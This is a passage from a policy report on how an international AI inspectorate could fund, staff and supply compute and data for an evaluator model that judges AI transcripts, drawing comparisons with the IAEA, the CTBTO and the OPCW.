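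A treaty body could therefore afford the judge but would struggle to pay for an Apertus-sized model. No existing inspectorate has a budget anywhere near the cost of a frontier model. Even the judge might be harder to fund than the 3% figure suggests. The IAEA's members held its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, without an increase for inflation, cutting €51 million from the two-year budget its staff had proposed. The staff searched the whole agency for savings and found €4.4 million over two years, less than the judge would cost in one year.

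The CTBTO also froze its budget for 2026 and 2027, and its executive secretary called voluntary contributions "increasingly critical". At the IAEA, €159.4 million of operating activities in 2026 fall outside the regular budget and depend on extra money from donors. A new inspectorate would ask the same governments for money. If they treated the evaluator as an optional extra, it would depend on whichever donor cared most about it.

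### Computing

A national supercomputing centre is the most realistic source of chips for pretraining, as it was for Apertus. Most of the Apertus-sized model's cost is computing, so a host that donated it could cut the cash bill to little more than salaries. But the host could then stop the project or give its own scientists priority, and its technicians could, in principle, read or alter the files. A written grant covering the entire run would help protect the project's place in the queue, and the hashes, repeat checks and second-country copies described earlier would limit the other risks.

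EuroHPC's machines have several public owners, so it would be harder for a single government to withdraw one from the project. But an applicant may wait six months for a grant of computing time, and the American or Chinese government could regard a model trained there as European. Letting American and Chinese experts choose which parts of the training to repeat as a check would answer that objection better than promising neutrality.

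Donors can share the work of running a finished model much more easily than the work of pretraining one. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) described 115,000 GPU-hours donated for the release of Apertus, in one month and on 20 clusters in at least five countries. The donors included Amazon, the Swiss centre and Australia's national computing facility. At that rate, a year of an inspectorate's evaluations would take about two months. If one donor left, the others could take over its share within days. However, the arrangement suits public test questions better than confidential logs.

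Commercial clouds have a conflict of interest. Google builds frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have large stakes in companies that do. They could learn when an inspectorate was busy and perhaps what it was running. They can also raise their prices. Amazon's rate for H100s reserved in advance rose by 15% between August and October 2026. Early in the year, according to SemiAnalysis, there were hardly any chips to rent because existing customers would not give theirs up. Year-long contracts with two specialist providers would limit these risks.

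The inspectorate could buy its own chips for the judge. Training and evaluations together take 660,000 GPU-hours a year, which is 75 chips running continuously. A hundred H100s would leave some room for breakdowns and repeat tests. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million to $4 million before servers, networking and electricity. That is about as much as one to one and a half years' rent. The inspectorate could then keep its test questions and companies' logs on machines that only it controls.

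Buying chips for the Apertus-sized model does not make sense. The model would need about 4,000, which would cost $100 million to $160 million in total and be used for only five to nine months of each two-year cycle. A near-frontier model would need its own data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A tenth of that up-front cost would equal about 19 years of the IAEA's verification spending.

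An inspectorate that owns its hardware still depends on suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the US government restricts where the best ones can go. In November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as the US tightened those controls, EconoTimes reported. Suppliers and the US government have the most leverage before delivery, so an inspectorate should buy early and keep spares. Its choice of host country also determines which export rules apply.

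### Data and base models

The judge's most important supplier is the developer of its base model, because that company can stop publishing new models. The US government can also slow the supply. According to EconoTimes, American limits on advanced computing may delay Z.ai's next model until 2027. Using three base models from different countries protects against one developer's decision, but not against a general move away from open releases. If that happened, Apertus would matter more as a fallback, even if it was a weak one.

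Public text for pretraining comes from so many writers that none has much influence over the whole, although planted material remains a risk. The Swiss and European projects have published filtered collections that an inspectorate could reuse and that other researchers can search for problems.

Scored transcripts of AI behaviour are scarcer and give their supplier more power. If British experts score most of them, the judge will learn British ideas about what counts as harmful help or an acceptable refusal. The remedy is to have experts from several countries score the same transcripts separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. Using three scorers for each of 10,000 transcripts would take nine people instead of three and cost an extra $1.5 million a year, which is modest for scores that every later judge could use.

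The UN system's shared computing centre, UNICC, has evaluated the safety of language models with a laboratory at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus. EPFL describes the result as a practical framework that others can adapt to assess AI systems. The framework does not supply a trained judge or years of scored examples, but the partnership brings together a UN computing provider and people close to a fully open model, and an inspectorate would need both. UNICC could plausibly host the evaluator, which would keep it off a company's machines.

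Companies hold the most valuable records, including logs of real misuse and tests of models they have not released. If they choose what to hand over, they also shape what the judge learns. A company could supply thousands of reassuring transcripts and leave out the one kind of failure it wanted to hide. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that outside testers now get access at a company's discretion and one release at a time. It recommends agreements that combine several years of funding with access to models, including internal ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Inspectors should also draw the sample of training data themselves.

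The inspectorate's own inspections would be the best source in the long run. Fifty inspections a year, with 200 scored transcripts from each, would provide the full 10,000. The transcripts would come from current models and from cases that inspectors had investigated, much as NET-VISA learned from its analysts' corrections. But no transcripts would be available in the first year, and companies would want assurances that a judge trained on their records could not reveal them to a competitor.

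### Staff

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The nuclear and chemical bodies can recruit at these lower salaries partly because their specialists have few better-paid alternatives. The CTBTO had only 5% of its posts vacant in 2025. An AI inspectorate could not count on recruiting as easily, because AI companies would want to hire the same engineers.

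The full cost of $250,000 per person used above allows for pay somewhat above the inspectors' scale. Spending $500,000 on each of the judge's ten engineers would add $2.5 million a year and bring the total to about $8.5 million. That is affordable, but paying an engineer several times as much as an experienced inspector could cause resentment, and UN pay rules might not allow it. Spending the same on each of the fifty builders of an Apertus-sized model would add $12.5 million a year.

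Staff can bring a supplier's influence into the inspectorate. Former employees of AI companies may still own shares, and an assessor who hopes to join a company has a reason not to offend it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes both risks. An engineer on loan from a government may also feel loyal to that government. The inspectorate could require staff to sell their shares, bar them from cases involving a recent employer or their own country, and impose a waiting period before they join a company they have inspected. Staff would have to be paid during the waiting period, or it would put off the best applicants.

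Nguyen and colleagues would accept engineers on loan from companies to build shared testing tools, but they want evaluators to have stable careers, with scholarships in exchange for public service. An inspectorate should not copy the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, because staff who had trained three or four generations of judges would be hard to replace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame that limit for a loss of expertise at the OPCW.

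The inspectorate could also contract the training out to a university or supercomputing centre that already employs the engineers, and focus its own hiring on experts who score transcripts and test the result. This would suit the Apertus-sized model particularly well. The contractor would have a chance to tamper with the model, so the inspectorate should keep control of the acceptance tests and the scored examples they rely on.

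### Who pays

Assessed dues, which every member state must pay according to an agreed scale, are the most neutral way to fund the evaluator. They still give influence to the biggest payers, who can pay late or threaten to leave. The IAEA had cash-flow trouble in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after members responded. An inspectorate could protect the evaluator with a reserve of $6 million, enough to run it for a year without new money.

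Voluntary gifts are quicker to arrange but let donors choose what gets built. The IAEA's member-state support programmes limit this by having the agency set the priorities. An AI inspectorate could also cap each donor's contribution, for example at a fifth of the evaluator's budget, and refuse gifts tied to a particular base model or test.

A levy on developers would raise more than enough. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, into a common fund that chooses and pays independent assessors. At the same rate, Anthropic would pay about $20 million a year on its current computing spending of close to $40 billion. That is three times the cost of the judge, and three companies of that size could fund an Apertus-sized model.

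The fund prevents a company from choosing its own examiner, but the companies together could still threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie expect the industry to set up the fund itself, but a treaty could instead make states collect the levy and pass it on. The inspectorate would then have no financial dealings with the companies, though it would depend on the states where they are based, mainly the United States and China.

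Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money out of some work. They compare evaluators paid by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in 2008 after taking fees from the issuers they rated. Their plan for an American regulator uses only neutral money to decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, and spends industry money on shared testing equipment. An inspectorate could divide its budget the same way. The levy would pay for chips and software, and members' dues would pay for the scoring rules, the experts and the transcripts they score, which are a small part of the bill but determine what the judge will call a violation.
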